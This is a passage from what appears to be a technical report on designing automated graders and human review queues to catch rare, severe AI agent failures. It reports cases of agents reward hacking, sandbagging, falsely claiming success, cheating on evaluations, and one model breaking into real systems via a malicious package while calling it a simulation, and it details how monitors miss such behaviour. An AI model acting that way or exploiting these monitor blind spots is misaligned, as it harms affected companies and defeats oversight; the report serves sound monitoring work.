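Sealed cybersecurity exercises are a likely source of such overlap, since their commands can look just like those used in a real attack. If neither grader knows the target is fictional, both will tend to flag the exercise, however capable they are. *Latent Class Analysis* describes a similar problem with tests for schistosomiasis, a parasitic infection that can cause blood in the urine. Patients who have blood in their urine for another reason may get false positives on more than one test.

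Fanshawe and colleagues studied 1,309 patients with symptoms who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. Ten had cancer. The first test caught nine of them and the second missed the same person, so accepting either positive result left the sensitivity at 90%. If misses on the two tests had been independent, the expected sensitivity would have been 99%. Ten cancers are too few to show much about how often misses overlap in general.

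The false alarms are better evidence because there were many more of them. Of the 1,299 patients without cancer, 129 tested positive the first time. Of those, 63 (49%) also tested positive the second time, compared with 4% of the people whose first test was negative. If the tests had been run in series, the second would have removed only about half of the false alarms. The first positive result multiplied the odds of cancer by about 9, but a second one multiplied them by only about 1.8. Running the same grader twice on the same transcript may well give a similarly weak second check, although the figures may not carry over.

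### Judges that err in the same places

Many pipelines put a small classifier before a language model, in the hope that such different systems will make different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested a version of this idea in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, comparing two "decision models", Jev and the Decider, with language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. A decision model resembles a classifier in that it gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no explanation. The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much to run.

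All of them judged the same 5,003 items, each consisting of a piece of work and one criterion from a marking scheme. The items came from seven public benchmarks, which the researchers divided into nine panels. The work included student essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies. Human judgements served as the correct answers.

The researchers then took each decision model's 12 most confident errors on each of the seven panels that mostly used graded scales. Three language models judged each of these 84 errors, giving 252 verdicts per decision model. To estimate how many errors would match by chance, the researchers measured how often each language model gave the same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and correct label.

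| First model | Language-model verdicts that repeated its confident errors | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 96.0% | 50.3% |
| Decider | 86.5% | 47.9% |

Some of Jev's confident errors may not be clear errors. On the panels where several people rated each item, the raters had disagreed about 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors, so the correct answer was debatable. But the language models also repeated Jev's errors on a separate sample of 12 about medical replies, where the physicians had been unanimous on 11. On that sample, the models gave the same answer as Jev in 32 of 36 verdicts, compared with 10 expected if their verdicts were independent of Jev's.

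Rao and Callison-Burch also simulated cascades, in which the decision model answers everything and a language model replaces the answers it is unsure about. A cascade can't beat the language model on those replaced answers, because it uses the language model's own verdicts there. It can only do better on the answers it keeps:

gain over the language model = share kept × (decision model's accuracy on kept items − language model's accuracy on the same items)

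Combining the two kinds of model offered little gain because they were mostly right and wrong on the same kept items. With the cheaper language models as the second stage, no cascade beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points, even when the researchers used the correct answers to choose the threshold. More expensive language models didn't change this much. Cascades that started with the Decider were also limited because it was already the best single judge on most panels. Cascades saved money, and those that matched the best language model usually cost less than half as much.

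A grading pipeline differs slightly because it rechecks every transcript it flags but none that it drops. The results still suggest that a language model may well agree with a classifier that confidently flags a harmless transcript, and that running one over the dropped transcripts may not recover a severe failure the classifier confidently missed. But none of the items were agent transcripts, and some of the overlap probably came from vague marking criteria that every model interpreted the same way. A precise case definition might reduce it.

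Language models on a panel also tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate logically, for example whether one contradicts the other. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. If the models had made independent errors, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. People also disagreed about many of these items, so the models probably share fewer clear mistakes than this count suggests.

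Kohli summarises the overlap as an effective number of independent judges:

effective judges = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.39 are worth about 2.2 independent ones. If the correlation stayed the same, adding more could never bring the total above 2.6. This is useful as a warning against reading too much into a unanimous vote, but the number combines misses with false alarms, which have opposite effects in a series, so it can't predict how a pipeline will perform.

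### Measuring dependence

To measure dependence, the developer needs both graders' verdicts on the same transcripts, including those that the first grader drops. It then counts the transcripts flagged by both graders, only one or neither, separately for severe failures and harmless transcripts. The covariance for each group is the share of transcripts that both graders flag minus the product of the graders' individual flag rates.

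Researchers often convert this into a correlation, which can be misleading when false alarms are rare. If the first grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless transcripts and the second 5%, a correlation of only 0.1 between their false alarms would leave about 2,670 harmless transcripts in the human queue, instead of the 500 expected if their false alarms were independent. Precision would fall from 3.3% to about 0.6%. The largest possible correlation at these rates is about 0.44, which may look moderate but means that the second grader repeats every one of the first grader's false alarms.

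For graders in series, it's better to report the share of the first grader's false flags that the second grader passes on. This share is easy to estimate because nearly all flags are false when failures are this rare. If the second grader receives 10,019 transcripts and passes on 3,000, the developer doesn't need to label any of them to see that it is removing too few.

Shared misses are much harder to measure. If the developer tests both graders on 100 known failures, a first grader with 95% sensitivity will miss only about five, so any estimate of how many the second grader recovers depends on those five. Getting 50 misses would take about 1,000 known failures. Few developers have that many real failures, so most will probably have to plant some. Until they have measured the shared misses, the safest assumption is that a parallel pair's combined sensitivity is at the bottom of its possible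 range, which is 95% in the example.

The developer also needs to repeat these measurements when it changes the first grader. The second grader's sensitivity applies to the failures that the first grader passes on to it. A new first grader that passes on subtler failures could lower that sensitivity, even if the second grader stays the same.

### Making the stages differ

Noumi and colleagues recommend that the second stage use a different model provider, a different kind of evidence, or a rule that checks something the first model can't fake. The evidence that switching providers helps is weak. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models which of two responses was better. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91–93% of the time, but they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.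 On average, errors were about as strongly correlated between leading models from different providers (0.42) as between three Google models (0.40).

Pairing a leading model with a small open-weight one reduced the correlation to 0.07, but the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time. A coin toss also makes errors that are independent of any other judge's, and it is useless as a second stage because its likelihood ratio is 1. Adding five small models to six leading ones roughly doubled the effective number of judges, but the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three models from different providers.

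*Optimising classification of Parkinson's disease* shows how little an independent check can add. The researchers confirmed that the results of their tests were almost uncorrelated, then added a sleep questionnaire to a smell test. The questionnaire cut the false-positive rate from 3.6% to 3.0% when the tests caught 80% of cases, but raised it slightly when they caught 90%.

Rewording the prompt also seems to do little to make judges' errors more independent. Hossain and colleagues gave their small models two styles of prompt, and on their main dataset, errors were no more correlated between judges with the same style than between judges with different styles. Restructuring the task may help more. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) examined omissions in AI-written clinical notes. A two-stage pipeline that checked individual facts scored 0.80, while a single judge from the same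 model family scored 0.67. This result shows better accuracy rather than independent errors, but it suggests that a second grader working through a list of specific questions could notice things that a grader making an overall assessment would miss.

Giving the second stage new evidence is probably the best way to make its errors differ from the first stage's. Two language models reading the same commands can't tell a fictional target from a real one if the transcript doesn't show which it is. A simple rule can compare the addresses in the network log with a list of the test's own machines. The rule's errors come from gaps in the log or an outdated list, which have little to do with how a language model reads a transcript.

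A rule like this can also lose severe failures if the developer bases it on the wrong facts. A rule that cleared every flag from tests listed as offline would have discarded the break-ins Anthropic found in July. The rule should clear a flag only when a complete network log shows that all traffic stayed on the test's own machines, and it should send the transcript to the next stage if the log is missing.

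## Choosing the automated graders and what each one sees

The running example specifies the graders' error rates but not their design. A developer has to choose among text rules, trained classifiers, prompted language models and panels of several models, listed here roughly from cheapest to most expensive. The developer also has to decide which parts of a transcript each grader reads, because even an expensive grader can miss a failure if it reads the wrong parts.

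### Text rules and log checks

*Scanners*, a documentation page from the UK AI Security Institute, gives the example of a text rule, written in a few lines of code, that searches a model's messages for "password", "secret" and "token". Such a rule takes almost no compute, so it can cover every transcript.

Keyword searches detect words, which are an imperfect sign of behaviour. METR (2025) used them, among other methods, to build MALT, a dataset of 10,919 agent transcripts. Searching for words like "exploit" and "hack" helped METR find reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in a task instead of doing the work. METR also looked for naturally occurring cases of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, and found none. There may have been none, but an agent that does a task badly on purpose may never write a word that a rule could search for.

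Rules are more dependable when they check facts in a log. If an agent tells a customer that a refund has gone through, a rule can look for the refund in the database, regardless of how the agent phrased the claim. The developer should use a log check as the first stage for every failure that reliably leaves a record, but not for other failures.

### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, built several to detect "false success", where an agent reports finishing a task that it failed. The simplest counts words and pairs of words, gives more weight to unusual ones and adds up a score. It takes about a millisecond per transcript, so it could grade the example's million transcripts in about 17 minutes. The language-model judges were 3,300 times slower and would take 38 days, grading one transcript at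 a time.

The classifiers were also much more accurate. Advani measured this with AUROC, the probability that a grader gives a randomly chosen failure a higher score than a randomly chosen transcript without one. Random guessing scores 0.5. On customer-service transcripts, the classifiers reached 0.83, while no combination of five language-model judges and several prompts got above 0.65. On a second benchmark, where graders had to separate false successes from failures that the agent admitted, the classifiers scored 0.95 and the judges 0.54. In the customer-service transcripts, the judges tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had finished the job, but false successes also contain such messages.

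These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and current models may do better. The bigger problem for a developer looking for rare failures is that the classifiers were trained on hundreds of examples, including 616 false successes in customer service alone. Twenty severe failures are too few to train a classifier this way. It makes more sense to train one on a common behavior that usually precedes the failure, such as an agent using credentials it wasn't given, and use a later stage to identify the serious cases.

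An activation probe is also a trained classifier. It reads internal states that the model has already computed, so the only extra computation is running the probe. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier. But a developer who has stored only the text has to rerun the model on each transcript to recover the internal states, which removes most of the saving. Outside evaluators often can't get access to these states.

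Probes perform less well when the false-positive rate has to be low. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise conversations that could lead to significant harm. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of these conversations and the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues suggest using probes as a first filter at a false-positive rate of 20–40%, where they catch far more. In the example, that would send 200,000 to 400,000 harmless transcripts to the next grader, which is reasonable if the alternative is running a language model on all million.

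Kramár and colleagues' system accepts the probe's answer when the probe is confident and sends the uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to a language model. This gave a lower error rate than either grader alone, although the error bars were wide. The error measure weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses. That weighting suits a filter whose false alarms block paying users, but not a first stage whose misses no later grader will review.

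### Prompted language models

A prompted language model needs no training examples, and it can judge things no fixed pattern captures, such as whether a deletion went beyond what the user asked for. But Kramár and colleagues point out that monitoring all of a model's traffic with a comparably capable model could double the cost of running the original model. A prompted model therefore belongs in the second stage of most pipelines, or in the first stage for a small, high-risk group of transcripts.

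Dubois and colleagues, who include staff from UK AISI, CAISI, METR and RAND, describe a process for building an automated grader, which they call a scanner. The developer first decides what general question the analysis should answer, collects the transcripts in a database and reads some of them. The developer then turns the question into signals that a scanner could find, builds the scanner, checks it against human labels and uses the results.

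Their worked example is the refusal scanner that replaced the failed keyword search described earlier. They defined four categories, from no refusal to a persistent refusal to attempt the task, and ran the scanner on ten transcripts and then ten more. It sometimes continued the cybersecurity exercise instead of grading the transcript, so they rewrote the prompt. They then tested the scanner on 400 labelled samples. Its F1 score, which combines sensitivity and precision, was 0.998 for detecting whether a refusal had occurred, and it chose the correct category 99% of the time. When they reviewed the results, they still found models that had given up while claiming that the challenge was unsolvable, so they added this behaviour to the definition of an indirect refusal.

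A scanner for rare, severe failures is harder to validate because a sample of 400 transcripts will probably contain none. Dubois and colleagues suggest running a broader scanner, such as one that flags any internet use, over a larger dataset and having people label what it finds. They also recommend reviewing some transcripts that the broader scanner didn't flag, since it may miss the same failures as the original scanner.

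They also recommend that the scanner explain its reasoning before it gives a grade. It should cite the passages it relied on, because scanners sometimes report content that isn't in the transcript. Citations help reviewers dismiss false alarms quickly, but they don't help with misses, because a scanner that flagged nothing has no passages to cite. The developer should also repeat the validation whenever it changes the scanner's underlying model, since a different model may apply the same instructions differently.

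It's less clear how elaborate the instructions should be. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five ways of prompting a grader on essays, biology answers and potentially harmful chatbot replies. A single clear rubric did best, cutting the average scoring error by 9 to 25 percentage points relative to baseline graders. Splitting the rubric into separate criteria did consistently worse. This seems to conflict with the clinical-notes result in the previous section, where checking individual facts helped. Perhaps graders easily overlook an omission unless a question points to it, but can assess an essay as a whole.

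Average scoring error, like accuracy, is a poor measure of how well a grader catches rare failures. Developers should probably start with a single rubric, then test whether specific questions catch more of the failures they care about.

### Panels of models

CAISI's three reviewer models are the clearest published example of a panel. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, averaging their scores gives a finer-grained measure of confidence and reduces the effect of any one model's occasional mistakes.

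CAISI also used the panel to develop the rubric. It began with "overzealous" reviewers, told to flag any internet search or any successful solution that differed from the expected one. Staff read the flags and narrowed the rubric. Starting broad works well because false alarms are much easier to find than misses. Staff also used transcripts on which the reviewers disagreed to identify unclear rules.

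The reviewers did much better when they were given the score and the intended solution. Without the score, they had trouble telling whether the agent had passed, and without the solution, they kept mistaking legitimate answers to hacking exercises for cheating. Clearer rules in the agent's instructions also reduced false alarms.

The finished system found three GPT-5 runs and one o3 run in which the model solved a hacking exercise by looking up the answer online. Among 498 coding tasks, it found five where o4-mini passed the tests without properly fixing the problem. People confirmed each reported case, but CAISI gives no estimate of the system's sensitivity and warns that it may have missed other cases.

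A panel of three models costs roughly three times as much as one model, and the previous section showed that models often make the same mistakes. Replacing the second grader in the example with a panel would raise the number of model calls from 10,000 to about 30,000, which most developers could afford. Running the panel on all million transcripts would take 3 million calls, and the money would probably be better spent on a grader that reads different information.

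### How sensitive published graders are

Few studies report a grader's sensitivity at a stated false-positive rate. The table below applies the figures from McKenzie and colleagues and from METR to the running example, as if each grader were the first stage.

| Grader | Target | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Severe failures caught, of 20 | Harmless transcripts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
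| Best activation probe, McKenzie and colleagues | High-stakes conversations | 43% | 1% | 8.6 | 10,000 |
| Best language model, McKenzie and colleagues | High-stakes conversations | 55% | 1% | 11 | 10,000 |
| Best prompted monitors, METR | Reward hacking and sandbagging | 80–90% | 5% | 16–18 | 50,000 |

The example's first grader, with 95% sensitivity at a 1% false-positive rate, is better than any of these. A developer could plausibly match it for a failure that leaves a distinctive trace, such as contact with an outside address, but those rates look optimistic for subtler failures.

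The published figures may also be optimistic. Most of METR's sandbagging examples came from models it had instructed to underperform, and METR says these examples are often obvious. The dataset contains no severe, naturally occurring case of sandbagging. METR regards good performance on it as neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting real risks.

Even a grader that detects nothing can have high sensitivity. *trajectory-judge* (2026) describes a test in which researchers inserted faults into correct agent runs and showed a judge only the agent's final reply. For four of the six types of fault, the reply was identical to the one in the clean run, so the judge could not tell them apart. It still flagged 34–76% of the faulty runs, but it flagged the clean versions just as often. Anyone quoting a grader's sensitivity should first check that what the grader reads contains evidence of the failure,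 and should also give its flag rate on matching harmless transcripts.

### Showing or hiding the model's reasoning

A single setting often determines what a grader reads. In UK AISI's software, for example, a developer can show a scanner all messages, only the model's or only the user's. The choice that matters most is whether to include the model's written reasoning, and Anthropic's incidents of 2026 provide evidence both for and against including it.

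In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to get into a real security company's database. Throughout the incident, the model described the environment in its reasoning as a simulation. Anthropic later ran its offline monitor, a prompted Claude Opus 4.8 followed by a filter, on transcripts from three of the incidents.

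| Incident | Monitor sees the reasoning | Monitor doesn't see the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 and the malicious package | Flags about 1% of actions | Flags about 50% of actions |
| Internal research model's break-in | Flags the incident because the model wrote about the harm it had caused | Would probably miss it |
| Opus 4.7's attack on a real company | Flags about 50% of actions during the attack | No published figure |

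When the monitor could see Mythos 5's reasoning, it accepted that the activity was simulated and therefore permitted. Anthropic concluded that the monitor would probably have missed the incident. A 1% flag rate might produce a few flags in a run of many hours, but long harmless runs may well produce a few too. In the research model's case, the commands and their results didn't clearly show that any harm had occurred, and the monitor caught it only because the model noticed the harm and said so.

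METR similarly found that access to the agent's reasoning made a large difference to how well monitors detected sandbagging but little difference for reward hacking. METR's explanation is that reward hacking has to appear in the agent's output, such as its code, while much sandbagging doesn't have to.

Neither view is safe alone, so the developer should grade each transcript both with and without the reasoning and escalate it if either grader flags it. Grading without the reasoning adds one model call per transcript, but on a shorter text. If each view wrongly flags 5% of the 10,000 harmless transcripts that reach the second stage, the human queue grows from 500 harmless transcripts to at most 1,000, which adds up to about 83 hours of reading. The extra work seems worthwhile to catch a case like Mythos 5, although the evidence comes from three incidents at one company.

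Hiding the reasoning from a grader doesn't remove every misleading statement, because the grader still sees the prompts' false claim about internet access. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual tool results from the incident without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely than the original model to recognise a real system. A grader that reads only tool results might therefore be worth adding to detect break-ins, though it couldn't tell whether the user had authorised an action.

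The grader's instructions can make it miss failures in the same way. Anthropic also tested the classifier that blocks dangerous actions in its coding product. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic suggests that the research model's run looked unusually like an ordinary hacking exercise, which the classifier's instructions exempt from blocking. The case definition suggested earlier has a similar exclusion for sealed tests, which is another reason to use a network log to determine whether a test was sealed.

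Without an exclusion, a grader can flag too much. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, including many from before the model had reached the internet. In ordinary use, they would have stopped all three attacks. Anthropic doesn't use them in those tests because they would also stop most legitimate hacking exercises.

A grader can also assess the quality of a model's reasoning. Santano (2026) built a scanner for inconsistent reasoning in safety-evaluation transcripts in *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, and found it across several models and tasks. A similar scanner might detect when a model repeatedly explains away signs that its surroundings are real, but nobody seems to have tried this on a severe incident.

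### Long transcripts

A severe failure may occupy a few hundred tokens of a million-token transcript, and some graders miss it because of how they combine evidence. Suppose a probe scores every token and flags a transcript if the average score is above zero. A harmful passage of 500 tokens scores 10 per token, and every other token scores −1. In a transcript of 2,000 tokens, the average is 1.75, and the probe flags the transcript. If the same passage appears in a transcript of 1,000,000 tokens, the average is −0.99, and the probe does not flag it.

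Kramár and colleagues measured this effect by putting requests for help with cyberattacks into very long prompts filled with code. The harmless long prompts in their test averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Grader | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages over all tokens | 14% | 99% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, which learns a weighted average | 10% | 88% | 0.0% |
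| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11% | 55% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16% | 13% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 6% | 0.7% |
| Probe that takes the highest-scoring short window | 9% | 3% | 1.2% |

The last probe averages scores within windows of ten tokens and keeps only the highest average, so the rest of the transcript can't dilute a harmful passage. But a longer transcript has more windows that can score high by chance. Two other probes that used maximum scores caught every long attack but also flagged 44% and 82% of the long harmless prompts. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also worked well, but took 22 times the training resources.

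The larger Gemini models performed well on long inputs here, and newer models may do better. But finding an explicit request in a large amount of unrelated code is probably easier than noticing one bad action among thousands of similar ones. Dubois and colleagues list the effect of transcript length on scanners as an open question and recommend splitting long transcripts into smaller units.

The units should overlap, because a failure split between two units may look harmless in each. If the developer splits a transcript of 1,000,000 tokens into segments of 50,000 and starts a new one every 40,000, there will be 25 segments with overlaps of 10,000 tokens. Any episode of up to 10,000 tokens will then appear in full in at least one segment. The grader reads about a quarter more text than it would without the overlap.

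False alarms build up over segments as they do over actions. If one flagged segment is enough to flag the transcript, and errors are independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per segment becomes about 2.5% for a transcript of 25 segments. Keeping the transcript's rate to 1% would require a rate of about 0.04% per segment. Splitting also hides any failure whose evidence is spread across distant parts of the run, so at least one grader still has to read the whole transcript.

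### Failures that appear only across turns

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. They used generated conversations, most with five to nine customer turns. A language-model judge scored each conversation on whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice and personalised its replies. A separate automated gate determined whether the conversation passed. Human reviewers read the full conversations and tool calls, and the researchers compared the reviewers' findings with what the automated system had caught.

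| Problems confirmed by human review | Caught automatically | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 9 recurring problems | 2 (22%) | 6.3–54.7% |
| 23 separate defects in 100 conversations | 0 (0%) | 0–14.3% |

The first interval is very wide, and the two batches appear to overlap, so neither percentage will apply to other systems. The conversations also over-represented complicated orders, which the system handled worst.

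The defects the judge missed mostly depended on how one turn related to another. In one conversation, a customer mentioned a dairy allergy halfway through and then asked the agent to confirm the order anyway. A judge has to compare the allergy with what is already in the cart to see the danger. In another, "confirm my order" referred to a proposal from three turns earlier, with two questions about caffeine in between. The judge was better at spotting problems within one reply, such as an invented statistic or an answer in the wrong language.

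The judge's notes suggest that language models can follow a conversation. The judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of these notes described a problem with order confirmation or the cart. The scoring scheme had no category for such problems, so the judge filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The gate didn't use the scores or notes. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a fixed rule, and all 220 passed.

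The low sensitivity in this case therefore came largely from how the developers had connected the parts. An "other" category helps only if the rule that turns the score into a flag uses it. A developer can check for the same fault by tracing one known failure through the grader's notes, its score and that rule.

Sending every note to a person wouldn't have been a good fix, though. The judge wrote notes on 57% of conversations. When two people independently labelled a sample of 80 without seeing the judge's output, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. Together they flagged 16, or 20% of the sample, so many of the judge's notes were probably false alarms. Zhang and colleagues propose adding the missing categories and showing the judge how the cart and the open proposal changed from turn to turn. For an agent with access to a company's systems, the equivalent would be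 a list of the files, accounts and permissions that differ between the start and end of the run. Such a list is usually much shorter than the transcript, so a grader could read it alongside each segment.

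## Setting thresholds when human time is limited

When a grader returns a score, its sensitivity and false-positive rate both depend on the threshold. If the developer lowers the threshold, the grader catches more severe failures but also flags more harmless transcripts. The first grader's 95% sensitivity and 1% false-positive rate are its rates at one possible threshold, and the best threshold depends on how many transcripts the later stages can handle.

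### The trade-off curve

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a grader's sensitivity against its false-positive rate at every possible threshold. It runs from a threshold so high that the grader flags nothing to one so low that it flags everything. AUROC, which Advani used to compare classifiers with language-model judges, is the area under this curve.

The area under the ROC curve gives equal weight to every false-positive rate from 0% to 100%. In the running example, even a 1% rate sends 10,000 harmless transcripts to the next stage, so the developer will never use most of the curve. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (Brabec and Machlica, 2018) describes the same problem in network intrusion detection. If a detector is usable only at false-positive rates up to 1 in 10,000, 99.99% of the area is irrelevant.

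Two invented graders show how misleading the area can be. The areas assume straight lines between the points.

| | Sensitivity at 1% false positives | Sensitivity at 10% false positives | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 50% | 98% | 0.96 |
| Grader B | 85% | 88% | 0.93 |

Grader A has the higher AUROC, but at a 1% false-positive rate it catches 10 of the 20 severe failures, while Grader B catches 17.

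Real monitors can also have a high AUROC but miss many cases at a practical threshold. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested monitors that combine a model's internal activations with the visible text. On two benchmarks, they had AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935 but caught only 64% and 72% of the target cases when thresholds were set for 5% false alarms. On a third benchmark, a monitor predicted whether an agent that had just read a malicious instruction would carry it out. Its AUROC was 0.922, but at the 5% setting it missed all 38 cases in which the agent did. Gao had planned for at least 40 such cases and doesn't treat the result as conclusive, but a monitor with any useful sensitivity would be very unlikely to miss all 38.

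AUROC can also understate the difference between two graders. When Advani let each grader flag 10% of the customer-service transcripts, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and the best language-model judge found 13%, compared with the 10% expected from flagging at random.

A detector can have a respectable AUROC even though its flags are very weak evidence. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.879. When 2% of runs contained an attack, it raised about 12 false alerts for every true one, and at a prevalence of 0.1% its precision would be 0.4%. A flag from this detector therefore multiplies the odds of an attack by only about four, compared with 95 for the first grader in the example.

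Some researchers instead use the area under the precision-recall curve for rare events. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that this measure isn't generally better than AUROC, and that it can favour improvements in subgroups where positive cases are already more common. In a pipeline, it could therefore favour graders that improve on the most familiar failures. It's simpler to compare graders' sensitivity at the false-positive rate that the next stage can handle.

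### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose a transcript has probability p of containing a severe failure. Reading it costs the developer the price of a review. Dropping it costs, on average, p times the harm from a missed failure. A review is therefore worth making when:

p > cost of a review ÷ cost of a miss

This assumes that the reviewer always recognises a failure. If reviewers catch only 80%, the break-even probability is 1.25 times as high.

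*Removable Defects* (2026) identifies this as Chow's rule, which dates from 1957, and concludes that an escalation threshold is "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant". The break-even probability of error varies widely between applications. In *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), on content moderation, a human review costs about 0.64 times as much as an undetected error, so a check pays off only when the model is more likely than not to be wrong. For a severe failure, if a review costs $20 and a miss costs $1 million, the break-even probability is 1 in 50,000.

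That is also the prevalence in the running example. If the developer had no graders, reading all 1,000,000 transcripts would cost $20 million and prevent up to $20 million of harm, so cost alone would just about justify reading everything. Once the graders have run, reviews of some transcripts are worth far more than others:

| Group of transcripts | Chance that one contains a severe failure | Average value of a $20 review |
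|---|---|---|
| Flagged by both graders | 1 in 30 | $33,000 |
| Flagged by the first, dropped by the second | 1 in 5,000 | $200 |
| Dropped by the first grader | 1 in 990,000 | $1 |

Under the cost rule, people should read all 10,019 transcripts that the first grader flags, which would take about 1,670 hours. Using the second grader to drop some of them would make no sense, because reading even the ones it rejects is worth ten times what it costs. A developer that has time for only about 500 reviews would run out of time long before further reviews stopped being worthwhile. On these figures, it should hire more reviewers before adjusting any thresholds.

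The figure of $1 million per miss is a guess. At $100,000 per miss, the transcripts that the second grader drops would be only just worth reading. The rule also assumes that a grader's scores are accurate probabilities, which they may not be. Of the transcripts that a language model rates as 20% likely to contain a break-in, one in five could contain one, or one in five hundred, and a developer with very few known failures can't easily find out which.

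### Spending a fixed number of reviews

With a limited queue, the developer has to solve a different problem:

maximise: first grader's sensitivity × second grader's sensitivity × reviewers' sensitivity

subject to: total grading cost ≤ compute budget, and transcripts sent to reviewers ≤ places in the queue

Without the limits, the best choice would be to flag everything, since a grader that does so never misses a failure, as *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) points out. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) compare agent monitors under a similar limit, maximising sensitivity while flagging less than 10% of harmless runs. In the running example, that limit would allow up to 100,000 false alarms, which is fine for a first stage but 200 times as many as the human queue can take.

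For this problem, the developer needs a good ranking of transcripts, not accurate probabilities. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) explains why, using the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933. Among all rules with the same rate of one type of error, the rule that ranks cases by their likelihood ratio has the lowest rate of the other type. Any score that puts transcripts in the same order works equally well.

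Suppose the reviewers have time for about 500 transcripts, roughly what the current pipeline sends them. The developer worries about the failure that the first grader misses and lowers its threshold. Its sensitivity rises from 95% to 99%, and its false-positive rate from 1% to 5%. The second grader now receives about 50,000 harmless transcripts instead of 10,000. To keep the human queue at the same length, it can pass on only 1% of them instead of 5%, so the developer has to raise its threshold. Suppose that this lowers its sensitivity from 90% to 85%:

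before: 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%

after: 0.99 × 0.85 = 84.2%

The change was meant to get more failures to a reviewer, but slightly fewer now reach one, and the second grader has to read five times as many transcripts.

Lowering the first threshold flagged another 40,000 harmless transcripts and 0.8 severe failures. That is 1 failure in 50,000 transcripts, the same rate as in ungraded traffic. The developer can check any threshold change by dividing the rise in sensitivity by the rise in the false-positive rate. This ratio is the slope of the ROC curve between the two thresholds, and also the likelihood ratio for transcripts that score between them. Here both rates rose by 4 percentage points, so the ratio is 1 and a score in that range provides no evidence of a failure.

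Loosening the first stage can still help if the second grader copes well with the larger load:

| Second grader's sensitivity when it passes 1% of false flags | Share of failures that reach reviewers |
|---|---|
| 90% | 89.1% |
| 87% | 86.1% |
| 86.4% | 85.5% (no change) |
| 85% | 84.2% |
| 80% | 79.2% |

The second grader is more likely to stay above 86.4% if it reads evidence that the first one doesn't, such as a network log that rules out most of the new flags. The developer should remeasure the second grader's sensitivity after any change to the first grader.

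Loosening a threshold also helps when the human review queue has room. With 2,500 places, the developer could loosen the first grader and keep the second at a 5% false-positive rate and 90% sensitivity, and 89.1% of failures would reach reviewers. But it might be better to leave the first grader unchanged and let the second send reviewers 25% of the 10,000 harmless transcripts it receives. If that raised the second grader's sensitivity to 97%, 92.2% of failures would reach reviewers without any additional automated grading. The developer should compare both options before deciding how to use new places.

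A real first stage may already flag as many transcripts as the loosened one. In *StepShield* (2026), the best detector of rogue agents was a language-model judge that caught 95.4% of them with a false-positive rate of 5.6%. At that rate, about 56,000 of every million harmless transcripts would go to the second grader. A set of static rules caught 86% of rogue agents but also flagged 78% of harmless runs, so its flags barely distinguished the two.

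### Keeping the queue at its planned length

A threshold that produces the right number of flags in testing may not do so in use. On a benchmark with malicious instructions, Gao set thresholds for a 10% false-alarm rate, but the rate on the test cases was 18.7–20.0%. An error of that size would roughly double the reviewers' workload.

The developer can avoid this by giving reviewers the 500 highest-scoring transcripts in each batch, whatever their scores. This needs no labels, only a count of transcripts. But the effective threshold then depends on what else is in the batch. If a team runs thousands of hacking exercises in one week, a real break-in that would normally rank 300th might rank 700th and never reach a reviewer. The developer should record the lowest score that reaches reviewers in each batch and add reviewing time when it rises sharply.

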